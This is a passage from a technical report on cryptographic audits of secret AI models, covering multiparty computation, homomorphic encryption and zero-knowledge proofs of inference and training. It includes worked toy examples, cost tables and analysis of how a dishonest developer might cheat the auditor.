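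In a garbled circuit, one party writes the function as a circuit of simple gates on bits and replaces the two possible values of every bit with random keys. It encrypts each gate's table so that the other party, with one key for each input, can decrypt only the one row that holds the key for the gate's output. The second party works through the circuit this way without knowing which bits its keys represent. This takes few rounds of messages, which suits a connection with long delays, but the first party has to send a new encrypted table for nearly every gate each time they run the computation.

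Oblivious transfer can replace the dealer. It lets one party pick one of two messages without seeing the other, and without the sender learning which was picked. Suppose the developer wants to multiply its weight of 7 by a secret bit of the auditor's, working modulo 101. The developer picks a random number, 40, and offers the messages −40, which is 61, and 7 − 40, which is 68. If the bit is 1, the auditor takes 68, and 68 + 40 = 108, which is 7. If the bit is 0, the auditor takes 61, and 61 + 40 = 101, which is 0. In both cases, the two parties hold pieces that add up to 7 times the bit. Multiplying by a 32-bit number takes 32 such transfers, one for each bit.

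Function secret sharing moves the work into the preparation phase. Suppose the dealer picks a random mask, 20, and makes a table of ReLU shifted by 20 places, so that entry 17 contains ReLU(17 − 20) = 0. It splits the mask and every entry into two pieces and gives each party one piece of each. During the run, the parties reveal only x + 20. If x is −3, they see 17 and look up their pieces of entry 17. The developer's piece is 64 and the auditor's is 37, which add up to 101, or 0 modulo 101. This takes one exchange of messages instead of a bit-by-bit comparison.

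A table for 32-bit numbers would have 4.3 billion entries, so function secret sharing compresses each party's share of the table into a short key from which the party can calculate any entry. The simplest kind of key is about half a kilobyte, but the parties need new keys for every nonlinear step on every number. Preparing one run of BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters, on 128 tokens requires 17.1 GB of such material, according to *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026). Llama-2-7B requires 256 GB.

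Multiplication takes less work with a third server because the servers don't need triples. In the scheme described earlier, each of the three servers holds two of the three pieces of every number. Multiplying two numbers produces nine products of pieces, and at least one server already holds both factors of each product. Each server calculates its share of the products alone, then sends one masked number to another server.

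### Measured costs on language models

The table gives the time for one run of the model, which produces one token. All the systems in it assume semi-honest parties.

| System | Who computes | Model and text length | Hardware and network | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three servers | LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens | 128 virtual CPU cores per server, 20 Gbit/s | About 200 s | 1.8 GB |
| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer | Llama-2-7B, 131 tokens | A100 GPU, 9.4 Gbit/s | 22 s, after preparation | 256 GB of keys |
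| CrypTen | Two parties and a dealer | Llama-2-7B, 512 tokens | Two A100 GPUs, 10 GB/s | 429 s | 702 GB |
| SOAL | Two parties and a dealer | Llama-2-7B, 512 tokens | Two A100 GPUs, 10 GB/s | 194 s | 261 GB |
| SOAL | Two parties and a dealer | Mixtral 8x7B, 512 tokens | Two A100 GPUs, 10 GB/s | 668 s | 985 GB |
| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer | GPT-2, 1,024 tokens | Two A100 GPUs, 10 GB/s | 25 s, after preparation | 16 GB, plus 256 GB of keys |
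| SOAL with SIGMA's method | Two parties and a dealer | GPT-2, 1,024 tokens | Two A100 GPUs, 10 GB/s | 18 s, after preparation | 13 GB, plus 165 GB of keys |

PUMA reports a time of under five minutes per token, compared with more than 13 minutes for the same task with BumbleBee, which has no third server. On 50 text samples, the shared model's perplexity was 14.53, against 14.59 for the original, so the conversion changed it very little.

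*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reports that SIGMA took 22 seconds on Llama-2-7B, but this time does not appear to include sending the keys. Sending the 256 GB of keys would take another 3.6 minutes at 9.4 Gbit/s and nearly two hours at 305 Mbit/s, the slower connection in the same experiments. The paper reports 22.2 seconds over the slower connection, only 0.1 seconds more than over the fast one. This figure probably leaves out most of the waiting, since each message is delayed by 60 milliseconds and each of the model's 32 blocks needs several exchanges.

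If the regulator schedules the audit, the dealer can deliver the keys the night before, so the transfer may not be a problem. Both sides still have to store the keys, and they can use each one only once.

*Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026) describes SOAL, a protocol that handles the very large activations that make it hard to choose a fixed-point scale. These activations tend to occur where a full stop, a line break or the marker for the start of a text first appears. SOAL puts such tokens in front of every prompt, which confines the large activations to known positions. The remaining values lie in a narrow range, so the protocol can approximate nonlinear functions in fewer steps.

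SOAL also compares the scores at only four positions in each row, instead of searching the whole row for its maximum. These positions include the true maximum more than 90% of the time and usually a similar value otherwise. On Llama-2-7B, this cut the time for softmax from 200 seconds to 27 seconds and the data from 375 GB to 32 GB, while perplexity on WikiText-2 rose only from 5.55 to 5.58. In an audit, the developer would have to commit to the added tokens and use them in the public service too.

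The 10 GB/s connection in these tests would normally require both machines to be in the same building. If the developer and the auditor had a 1 Gbit/s link, sending the 261 GB that SOAL needs for each token would take about 35 minutes.

More recent work has improved on SIGMA by smaller margins. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) evaluate the nonlinear functions with the same two steps instead of designing a protocol for each. On BERT and GPT-style models, they report that it runs 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA, with keys 20% to 24% smaller.

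Mixture-of-experts models take little computation to prove, but they are difficult to use with secret questions. If the developer's side applies each expert's weights directly, it sees which expert a hidden token went to, which reveals something about the question. Running every expert hides the choice but gives up the savings in computation. *SecMoE* (2026) describes a two-party system that selects the expert secretly before computing, and reports that a model 63 times as large takes 15.2 times as long.

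### What a secret exam would take

Suppose the regulator gives Llama-2-7B a secret multiple-choice exam, with questions of about 130 tokens and one run per question. At SIGMA's speed, 200 questions take 73 minutes and use up 51 terabytes of keys, while 10,000 questions take 61 hours and use up about 2,560 terabytes. The dealer can prepare and deliver the keys in batches, but moving that much data is a bigger obstacle than the computing time.

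Written replies take far longer because the model has to produce them under the protocol, with one run per token, whereas a prover can check a finished reply in one run. In the same experiments, a 100-token reply took 2,260 seconds, or about 38 minutes. A regulator with secret questions therefore has a strong reason to use multiple choice or to ask the model to score given answers.

### Protecting the result from a developer who cheats

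These figures assume that the developer follows the protocol. Authentication codes stop a developer from turning a fail into a pass by sending 41 instead of 40, as in the earlier example.

Suppose the parties also hold pieces of a secret key, 9, that neither of them knows. For each shared value, they hold pieces of a tag equal to 9 times the value. If the model fails, both the verdict and its tag are 0. A developer who adds 1 to its piece of the verdict changes the verdict to 1, so it would also have to add 9 to its piece of the tag to make the two match. The developer does not know the key, so it can only guess what to add.

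Xue and colleagues use a modulus of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ and three independent tags per value. They calculate a chance of about 2⁻¹⁴⁸ that an altered value goes undetected, even over about four billion batches of checks. The parties also have to update the tags at every multiplication, so with three tags the matrix products take about four times the work.

Xue and colleagues estimate that protecting against malicious parties raises the key material prepared for one BERT-Base run from 17.1 GB to 37.6 GB and the total time on a fast local network from 18.8 to 43.9 seconds. Delivering the keys takes 37.6 of those 43.9 seconds. The figures for malicious parties come from a performance model, not a complete run. They propose putting a trusted hardware module in each server to generate the keys there, which cuts the estimated time to 3.8 seconds. The parties then have to trust the module, much as they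 would a secure enclave.

*Mosformer*, by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, reports measurements for three servers, at most one of which may be malicious. Privformer, an earlier system of this kind, takes about five times as long as the semi-honest system Ditto on a basic transformer. Comparisons account for about half of Privformer's running time on a local network and more than 80% over long distances. Mosformer instead makes comparisons using prepared keys whose correctness the servers can check, and repeats the key-based steps across the three servers to expose a server that cheats. One 32-bit comparison takes 18 rounds of messages and 760 bits.

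On the basic transformer, Mosformer ran 3.4 to 5.3 times as fast as Privformer and Falcon, another malicious-secure system. The Mosformer paper also reports speedups of 1.2 to 9 times over semi-honest systems, including PUMA and BumbleBee, on BERT and GPT-2. These comparisons count only the online phase, after the servers have prepared the keys. Cheng and colleagues regard malicious-secure transformer inference between two parties, with no helper, as an open problem. For now, an auditor who wants malicious security probably has to find a third server or a dealer that both sides trust.

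### Checking that the developer entered the committed weights

Authentication codes do not stop the developer from entering weights other than the committed ones, and Xue and colleagues list this input substitution among the attacks that their protections do not prevent. The auditor therefore also has to check the shared weights against the published commitment.

Recomputing a hash tree on the shares would take far too many multiplications, but a polynomial commitment allows a much cheaper check. Take the weights 3, −1, −2 and 1 again, and suppose that the developer committed to the polynomial 3 − x − 2x² + x³ + 20x⁴. The 20 is a random number that serves only as a mask. The check runs as follows:

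1. The developer splits the four weights and the 20 into authenticated pieces.
2. Only then does the auditor pick a random point, say 7.
3. The parties calculate the polynomial's value at 7 on their pieces. This takes only additions and multiplications by public numbers, so each party works alone.
4. They put the results together and get 84 modulo 101.
5. The developer proves that the committed polynomial also has the value 84 at 7.

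If the developer had entered 2 as the last weight, the parties would get 23 in the fourth step, and the developer could not prove that value. Without the authentication codes, the developer could change the 23 into 84 by altering its own piece. The random 20 keeps the 84 from revealing anything about the weights.

One such check covers the whole exam if the parties use the same authenticated pieces for every question. The check needs a prime modulus that suits the commitment scheme, but PUMA, SIGMA and Mosformer work modulo powers of two, so they would need an extra step to convert the pieces. That step must also be secure against a malicious developer.

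### Getting verification from private inference

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* proposes a less compute-intensive way to check which model ran. A provider who cannot see a prompt cannot tell which parts of it are a test, so the user hides three extra tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt. The user sets the attention mask so that the sentinels and the real tokens do not affect each other. A trusted party has already published the genuine model's logits for many such three-token sequences. After the run, the user compares the logits at the hidden positions with the published ones.

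The researchers compared logits by adding up the absolute differences. The same model on the same GPU differed from itself by at most 10.9 when they changed the number of prompts in a batch. An 8-bit copy differed by at least 3,499, and a copy after a single step of fine-tuning by at least 471. They recommend a threshold of 15 to 20, but their comparisons used 32-bit floating-point numbers. Llama 3.2 gives about 128,000 logits per position, so an average fixed-point error of 0.0001 per logit would add up to about 38 over three positions. An auditor would therefore have to measure a new threshold for a model converted to fixed-point numbers.

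A dishonest provider could also process only some of the tokens. Its chance of guessing the exact positions of three sentinels among 131 tokens is about 1 in 366,000, but if it skips just one token at random, it escapes detection about 98% of the time. To counter this, the user adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the prompt, and a small trained program identifies the pattern from the model's final activations. A provider who skips a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing the pattern at that token.

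The program identifies the right pattern about 99% of the time. If its errors are independent across positions, it will make at least one mistake on an honest run of 128 tokens about 72% of the time. The user would have to tolerate some mistakes, which makes it easier to skip tokens.

With SIGMA, the method took 22 seconds for one token of Llama-2-7B, compared with 370 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same type of GPU. FlashProve has since proved texts of 1,024 tokens from a much larger model in about a minute each, so the method's speed advantage over zkLLM no longer extends to proofs in general. The method's guarantee is also weaker than a proof's, because it is statistical and fails if all the computing parties collude.

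The method is a poor fit for auditing secret weights because it assumes that the weights are public and that a trusted party can run the model to prepare the logits. In an audit, only the developer could run it. The researchers mention that a zero-knowledge proof could be used to verify the published logits, which would tie the sentinels to the committed model. But a developer who knows all the sentinels could try to train another model that matches the committed one on those sequences and behaves differently on exam questions. The user also receives logits and final activations, which reveal a good deal about the weights. And if the protocol graded the exam itself and revealed only the verdict, a developer could alter the verdict without changing any sentinel.

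### Outsourcing a model whose weights are public

Outsourcing inference without revealing the prompt is much easier when the model's weights are public. In *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) consider a user who wants to run an open model but lacks the hardware. The user sends the work to two servers that do not collude, though either may be malicious. Neither server learns the prompt, and the user can check the answer with information that the model's owner published alongside the weights.

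Gupta and colleagues report that their protocol is about 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA and gives the servers no work beyond running the model. A user can run Llama-2-70B with 179 MB of local storage instead of 140 GB. A regulator with secret questions about biological weapons could use such a service to test an open model without buying the hardware. The regulator would need to choose two operators that do not collude, but neither would have to be the developer.

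*Maverick* (2026), unrelated to Meta's model of that name, describes another outsourcing system. The server does the matrix multiplications and the user's machine does the nonlinear steps, which avoids the most resource-intensive part of a multiparty run. The user can check the server's work after each token or in one batch at the end. The system can't keep the weights secret from the user, because a user who sees the results of enough matrix multiplications can work out the matrices.

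## Using homomorphic encryption when the test questions are secret

Multiparty computation keeps the questions secret, but the two sides exchange messages throughout the run, and the fastest systems need a trusted dealer. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), one side sends encrypted data, and the other computes on it without further communication, then returns the encrypted result. In an audit, either the questions or the weights can be encrypted.

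### Encrypted questions

Published systems for language models use the first arrangement:

1. The auditor creates a secret key and a set of evaluation keys, which let someone compute on ciphertexts without being able to read them.
2. The auditor encrypts the questions and sends them to the developer with the evaluation keys.
3. The developer runs the model on the ciphertexts. Its weights stay unencrypted on its own machines.
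4. The developer returns the encrypted scores for the next token. The auditor decrypts and grades them.

The developer learns only how long each question is, and the auditor can hide that by padding the questions to the same length. But the developer can return anything it likes. Suppose the exam tests knowledge of biological weapons, so a low score is a pass. The developer can multiply every ciphertext by 0, add values that favour the letter A, and send back the results. The auditor then decrypts an A for every question, which is right about a quarter of the time, and the model passes.

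In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the usual assumption that the server follows the protocol, and they treat the weights as public. An audit of a secret model would also need to guard against a server that breaks the protocol and keep the weights secret.

The noise in an encrypted result can reveal the developer's weights to the auditor. In Gentry's toy scheme with the key 1001, the ciphertext 17,020 encrypts a 1 with a noise of 3. If the developer multiplies it by a weight of 5, the auditor should learn only that 5 × 1 is odd. But the auditor has the key, so it can divide the result, 85,100, by 1001 and get a remainder of 15. It knows that the original noise was 3, so it learns that the weight is 5. To prevent this, the developer can add a large random even number, say 200, before returning the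 result. The remainder is then 215, which is still odd but no longer reveals the 5.

The other concerns the embedding table, the part of the weights that turns each token into a list of numbers. In Fan and colleagues' system, the client looks up its tokens in this table before encrypting them. An auditor doing the same would need a copy of the table, so the developer would have to either give away some of its weights or do the lookup under encryption, which takes much more computation.

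### Encrypted weights

Tlaie and Farrell describe the reverse arrangement, in which the auditor runs the model on its own questions using encrypted weights and the developer decrypts the result.

The auditor now knows which computation took place because it ran the computation itself. The developer still has to prove that the encrypted weights match its commitment, but only once for the whole exam. It also has to decrypt the result honestly. Suppose the model got 14 questions wrong and the limit is ten. The auditor adds a random number, say 560, to the encrypted count, so the developer decrypts 574 and cannot tell whether the model passed. But the developer could still subtract 5 from the result, which would turn 14 errors into 9. To catch this, the auditor also sends a second ciphertext containing the count multiplied by a secret factor, say 9, plus another random number. To subtract 5 from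 the first number without being caught, the developer would have to subtract 45 from the second, but it does not know the factor.

In this arrangement, the auditor needs the GPUs, and the developer has to send out its encrypted weights, which anyone with a copy could read if they later obtained the key. With the settings that *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses for Llama-3-8B, a ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and takes up as much as 24 MB, so eight billion encrypted weights could fill 5.8 TB. Multiplying two ciphertexts also takes far more work than multiplying a ciphertext by an ordinary number, so the running times given below would not apply. If a cloud company did the computing, the questions would need encryption too, under a key split between the auditor and the developer.

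### Approximate numbers in CKKS

Most FHE systems for neural networks use CKKS, the scheme for approximate real numbers. In a toy version with arithmetic modulo 101, a scale of 10 and a secret key of 7, the auditor encrypts 3.2 by multiplying it by the scale to get 32, then adding noise of 1 to get 33. The auditor picks a random number, 20, and computes 33 − 20 × 7 = −107, which is 95 modulo 101. The ciphertext is the pair (20, 95). To decrypt it, the auditor computes 95 + 20 × 7 = 235, which is 33 modulo 101, and divides by the scale to get 3.3.

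The answer is slightly wrong because CKKS treats the noise as part of the rounding error. The noise also protects the key. If the auditor published the exact decrypted score, 33, the developer could solve 20 × key = 33 − 95 modulo 101 and find that the key is 7. An auditor who uses CKKS should therefore publish only the verdict, not the decrypted scores.

### Packing and rotation

Real CKKS replaces the single numbers with polynomials, often with 65,536 coefficients, so one ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers in separate slots. Addition and multiplication work slot by slot on two ciphertexts, and a rotation moves every number along by a chosen number of slots. A program has to build everything else from these three operations.

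Take the small layer from the beginning, with the weights 3 and −1 for the first output and −2 and 1 for the second. The auditor packs the inputs 2 and 1 into one ciphertext, (2, 1). The developer arranges the weights by diagonals, (3, 1) and (−1, −2), and computes:

- first diagonal times the input: (3, 1) × (2, 1) = (6, 1)
- second diagonal times the rotated input: (−1, −2) × (1, 2) = (−1, −4)
- sum: (5, −3)

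These are the two outputs from before, and the developer needed only two multiplications and one rotation to compute them. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns has 1,024 diagonals and would need 1,023 rotations. The developer can reduce this to 62 by rotating the input by up to 31 places, adding the products in 32 groups, and then rotating each group's sum by a multiple of 32. The number of rotations matters because each one requires a key switch, which converts the result back to the original encryption key. Multiplying two ciphertexts also requires a key switch, and attention involves such multiplications because its queries and keys both depend on the secret question.

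The auditor supplies the evaluation keys for these switches. Jayashankar and colleagues put the size of these keys at 10 to 50 GB for machine-learning programs. Unlike SIGMA's keys, they can be reused throughout the exam.

### The multiplication budget

Suppose that a CKKS ciphertext starts with a modulus of 10,000 and a scale of 10, and the developer keeps multiplying 1.2 by 1.5:

1. 12 × 15 = 180. The scale is now 100, so the developer divides the ciphertext by 10 to restore it. This gives 18, or 1.8, but it also shrinks the modulus to 1,000.
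2. 18 × 15 = 270, which becomes 27, or 2.7. The modulus is now 100.
3. 27 × 15 = 405, which leaves 5 modulo 100. The result reads as 0.05 instead of 4.05.

The budget allowed two multiplications, or two levels. Multiplying also increases the noise. If the 12 and the 15 each had a noise of 1, the first product would be 13 × 16 = 208, and after the division the error would have grown from 1 to about 3.

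A larger starting modulus would allow more multiplications, but security limits how large it can be for a given polynomial size. Language models need far more levels than this limit allows. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, note that a polynomial of degree 15 uses four levels and one of degree 127 uses seven, and every softmax, normalisation and activation function needs at least one such polynomial.

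When the budget runs out, the developer has to bootstrap the ciphertext, which involves decrypting it under encryption. The difficult step is taking the remainder, because no polynomial does that exactly. CKKS approximates it with a sine wave, which also repeats at regular intervals. The approximation is accurate only for values between −1 and 1, so Park and colleagues divide every number by an estimated maximum before bootstrapping and multiply by the same maximum afterwards.

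Bootstrapping uses up much of the budget it restores. In Cerium, it consumes 33 levels and returns the ciphertext at level 18. Running Llama-3-8B on a 128-token text takes 5,890 bootstraps. At 14.5 milliseconds each on one Nvidia B200, they would account for about 85 of the run's 241 seconds on that GPU.

### Running times on language models

*EncryptedLLM* (de Castro, Escudero and colleagues, ICML 2025) reported that a GPU ran an encrypted GPT-2 more than 200 times as fast as a CPU. Since then, several teams have published running times for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

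Park and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards, using a 4,096-token text with only the last 128 tokens encrypted. They timed one of the model's 32 blocks, and multiplying by 32 gives 85 seconds for the prompt and 33 seconds for each further token, not counting the step that chooses the token. Jayashankar and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B in full with Cerium. An early version of their paper gave 295 seconds on eight H100s and 134 seconds on eight B200s, which Park and colleagues still cite. The version for the SOSP conference in autumn 2026 gives 62 and 43 seconds.

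Fan and colleagues published Themis, an open-source system that needs only one H100. The fastest times come from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a compiler that decides how to divide an encrypted run among several GPUs. The builders of each system reported their own times in the table, all for the run that produces the first token.

| System | Model | GPUs | Encrypted tokens | Time |
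|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | Last 128 of 4,096 | 85 s |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100 | 128 | 62 s |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | 8 B200 | 128 | 43 s |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 128 | 366 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 128 | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100 | 128 | 25.3 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 128 | 21.6 s |

TurboFHE is faster than Cerium mostly because it writes the model differently in CKKS operations. When both systems ran the same encrypted program, TurboFHE was at most 1.24 times as fast, and that gain came from dividing the work better. Further changes to how the model is written may reduce these times without new hardware.

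Encrypted runs still take far longer than ordinary ones. Llama-3-8B processes 128 unencrypted tokens in about 0.03 seconds on one H100, while Cerium takes 370 seconds on the same GPU, about 12,000 times as long. *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20 systems, also reports a gap of roughly four orders of magnitude. Only 20% of the surveyed systems run an unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. The others encrypt part of the prompt, replace some functions or retrain the model, and auditors who test a retrained model learn little about the one that hospitals use.

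A secret multiple-choice exam is feasible. With TurboFHE on one H100, 200 questions of 128 tokens take a little over five hours. 10,000 questions take 11 days, which costs about $800 if an H100 costs $3 an hour. Eight H100s finish the 10,000 questions in 33 hours if each GPU works on its own questions, compared with 70 hours if every question is split among all eight.

However, 128 tokens are only about 95 words. Park and colleagues' method helps if the long part of the prompt is not secret, because the auditor can send instructions and worked examples unencrypted and encrypt only the question at the end.

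An exam also suits batching, because the auditor has many questions to ask. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, point out that packing several queries into one ciphertext assumes either that different users share a key or that one user has many queries. Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026), in *Terrazzo*, report 7.04 seconds per input for BERT-Base when 256 inputs run together on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The whole batch takes about half an hour, which is acceptable for an exam but would be too slow for a chatbot.

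Written replies are much harder. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per generated token on a GPU, for models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B and texts of 512 to about 8,000 tokens. Lim and colleagues describe text generation entirely under encryption as an open problem, because the developer has to store the attention keys and values of earlier tokens, choose each token and look up its embedding without decrypting anything. The auditor could instead decrypt the scores after each step, pick the token and send it back encrypted. A 100-token reply would take almost an hour at Park and colleagues' speed, and the auditor would see 100 sets of scores from a secret model.

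### Checking that the developer ran the committed model

FHE alone does not show which model ran, so the developer would have to add a zero-knowledge proof that it produced the returned ciphertexts by running the committed weights on the encrypted questions. The public inputs to the proof would be the encrypted questions, the evaluation keys, the returned ciphertexts and the commitment to the weights. The auditor could then trust that the answers it decrypts came from the committed model, and the developer would still not have seen the questions.

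The proof is difficult because it has to cover the encrypted run instead of the ordinary one, which makes the statement to be proved much larger. With Cerium's settings, a ciphertext has two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each, and the program splits every coefficient into as many as 51 remainders. Multiplying 32,768 encrypted numbers by weights can therefore take 6.7 million small multiplications, or about 200 for each product, not counting rotations or bootstraps.

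FlashProve gives a rough idea of how long the proof could take. Proving an ordinary run takes at least 72 times as long as the run itself. If the same factor applied to TurboFHE's 94.5 seconds, the proof for one question would take nearly two hours on an H100, and 10,000 questions would take more than two years. The true factor could be lower, since FHE already uses exact modular arithmetic, or higher, since each change of modulus needs its own range checks.

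An auditor could get weaker evidence with much less computation by hiding decoys among the real questions, much as Dong and colleagues do in *Fusion*. After the developer has returned all its ciphertexts, the auditor reveals which questions were decoys, and the developer uses an ordinary proof of inference to prove the committed model's answers to them. The auditor then compares the proven answers with the ones it decrypted. If the developer tampered with 10% of the answers, 44 randomly placed decoys would have a 99% chance of including at least one of these.

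The decoys have to resemble the real questions, because a substitute model that differs only on biological weapons would pass if the decoys were about general medicine. The auditor also has to allow for some mismatches even when nobody cheats, since the encrypted run and the proof use different approximations of the model.

The auditor should also avoid reacting to the results of individual questions. A dishonest developer could add a step that garbles the result only if a question contains a certain word. If the auditor then asked the developer to rerun that question, the developer would learn that it contained the word.

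### Comparing FHE with multiparty computation

*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compared FHE with two kinds of two-party computation, all on Nvidia A6000 GPUs. One kind uses function secret sharing, as in SIGMA. The other, an improved version of CrypTen, compares numbers bit by bit. The largest language model in the study was BERT-Base. The table gives the time for one text of 128 tokens, including the preparation for multiparty computation.

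| Connection between the parties | Function secret sharing | Bit-by-bit comparison | FHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same building, 1 GB/s | 24 s | 9.1 s | 149 s |
| Long distance, 1 GB/s | 55 s | 187 s | 149 s |
| Long distance, 70 MB/s | 301 s | 243 s | 149 s |

FHE takes the same time on any connection, so it is the fastest method on the slow one. One of the two long-distance rows applies to an auditor and a developer in different cities.

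Batching favours multiparty computation, because 128 questions can share each network delay. With batching, the bit-by-bit method takes about 7 seconds per question over the faster long-distance connection. SIGMA's method takes about 2 seconds per question if the keys have already arrived and about 24 seconds if they have not.

The 149 seconds for FHE is an estimate, since the largest layer of BERT-Base did not fit into the GPU's memory. The estimate also relies on an older FHE library. TurboFHE runs the same model in 15 seconds on one H100, and Terrazzo takes 7 seconds per input, about as long as the bit-by-bit method. The hardware differs, but these results suggest that FHE has caught up when the parties are far apart, except with systems whose keys are already in place.

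The difference in traffic is much larger. SIGMA's keys for 10,000 questions on Llama-2-7B take up about 2,560 TB. With FHE, the auditor sends up to 50 GB of evaluation keys once. Llama-3-8B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so a question of 128 tokens fills 16 ciphertexts, which take up at most 380 MB in total. The keys and 10,000 questions together take up less than 4 TB.

Huang and colleagues found that charges for sending data make up most of the cost of multiparty computation, while the cost of FHE is fairly low and mainly GPU time. At the price they use for a fast connection, $0.02 per gigabyte, delivering SIGMA's keys for 10,000 questions would cost about $51,000. The same number of questions under FHE would need about $800 of GPU time.

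FHE used the most energy in most of the settings Huang and colleagues tested, and the bit-by-bit method used the least, although on small models it could waste nearly half of its energy waiting for the network. Their totals leave out the energy used by long-distance networks, which they estimate at roughly 850 joules per gigabyte. Including it could reverse the order for a large model. Sending SIGMA's 256 GB of keys for one question would use about 218 kilojoules, while an H100 running at its full 700 watts for TurboFHE's 94.5 seconds would use about 66 kilojoules.

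These comparisons assume that everyone follows the protocol. Protecting multiparty computation against malicious parties slightly more than doubles Xue and colleagues' estimated time for BERT-Base, and a single check can confirm that the secret-shared weights match the commitment. FHE would need the proof of the encrypted run to give the same guarantee, so an auditor who distrusts the developer may still prefer multiparty computation despite its network traffic.

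## Proving how a model was trained

An exam tests only the finished model. A regulator may also want to know how the developer trained it, for instance whether the training data included a particular hospital's patient records, or whether the developer kept to a legal limit on computing power. A proof can cover part of each claim.

| Claim | What a proof can express | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
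| The model came from this data | Training on the committed data gives the committed weights | Whether the data are genuine |
| Training followed this procedure | Every step obeyed the declared rule | Whether the developer tried other runs and kept this one |
| That data was not used | Nothing in the committed data resembles it, by a fixed measure of similarity | Copies that the measure does not recognise |
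| Training stayed within a compute limit | The number of operations in the proven run | Operations in any other run |

All four depend on the starting weights. A developer who could start from secret weights could train a model on forbidden data, call the result its starting point and prove one harmless training step from there. The auditor should therefore insist on random starting weights or those of a public model. The proof covers only the training after that point, so it would not reveal whether the public model had already been trained on the forbidden data.

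The compute limit is the hardest claim to prove because it covers everything the developer did, including training runs it didn't declare. For example, the developer could first train a much larger model and use its outputs as training data for the declared model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for chips that count their own operations, which would also record undeclared runs. It cites an estimate that these chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough data centres.

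### Proving one step, then all of them

Training by gradient descent repeats one small calculation many times. Suppose a network has a single weight, currently 3, and should turn the input 2 into 5. The forward pass gives 3 × 2 = 6, so the error is 1. The backward pass calculates the gradient, or how fast the squared error grows with the weight, which is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The update then moves the weight in the opposite direction, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the new weight is 3 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.6.

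A proof of training covers the whole chain of such steps:

1. The developer commits to the data and the starting weights.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which training uses the data. A developer who chose the order could plant hidden behaviour in the model.
3. For each step, the developer proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, and commits to the new weights. In the example, the proof system checks that 3 × 2 = 6, 6 − 5 = 1, 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 and, in tenths, 30 − 4 = 26.
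4. The auditor checks that each step starts from the weights the previous one committed to, and that the last commitment is the one in the public register.

The developer can merge the proofs of the steps, as it can with the layers of a network.

Rounding matters more in training than in testing a model, because each weight update is tiny. Suppose the weights are stored in hundredths, the gradient is 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.01, so the weight should change by 0.006. If the system drops fractions of a hundredth, the weight doesn't change. If it rounds to the nearest hundredth, the weight changes by 0.01. To prove that 7 ÷ 4 rounds to 2, the developer supplies a remainder of 2, and the proof system checks that 2 × 7 + 4 = 8 × 2 + 2 and that the remainder is below 8.

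### Why the cost grows with the length of training

A layer's forward pass contains one large matrix product. Its backward pass contains two, one for the gradients of the weights and one for the error passed to the previous layer. Proving one training example therefore takes about three times as much work as proving one answer of the same length.

Proving a short training run of 10,000 steps with 32 examples each would take about as much work as proving 960,000 answers. The regulator's largest exam has 10,000 answers. Training for twice as long would double the work of proving the run but leave the exam the same size.

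### ZkAudit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* describes ZkAudit, a two-stage protocol for small networks. In the training stage, the developer publishes commitments to the data and the final weights, with proofs that gradient descent on that data produced those weights. In the audit stage, a user proposes any function of the data and the weights, and the developer publishes its output with a proof that it was computed correctly.

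The researchers tested the image classifier MobileNet v2 and a small film recommender. The table gives the time to prove training on one example, on an Amazon machine rented at $1.286 an hour.

| Fixed-point scale | Image classifier | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | | 3.2 s |
| 4,096 | 47.5 s | 5.5 s |
| 8,192 | 87.8 s | 10.5 s |
| 16,384 | 167 s | 23.8 s |
| 32,768 | 328 s | |

Doubling the scale roughly doubles the time, because the lookup tables grow with it. The classifier needs the largest scale to come within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary floating-point training. Checking a proof takes about ten milliseconds.

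One of the datasets contains 15,557 photographs of skin diseases. At 328 seconds per photograph, proving a single pass would take about 1,420 hours and cost about $1,825, and training normally makes several passes. The paper's lowest estimate for a training proof is $282, for a developer willing to lose up to 1% of accuracy. The researchers ran the training in full but only estimated the cost of proving it.

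They also priced several audits:

| Audit | What the function computes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Where an item ranks among the recommender's suggestions, from a random sample | $0.42 to within 5 percentage points, $10.59 to within 1 |
| Copyright | Whether any of 1,020 training images resembles a rights holder's work | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change if the inputs change, by training the model twice | $8,456 |

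Only the figure for the counterfactual audit clearly includes proofs of training. The other audits also need a proof of training, because without one the developer could search a clean dataset that it never trained the model on.

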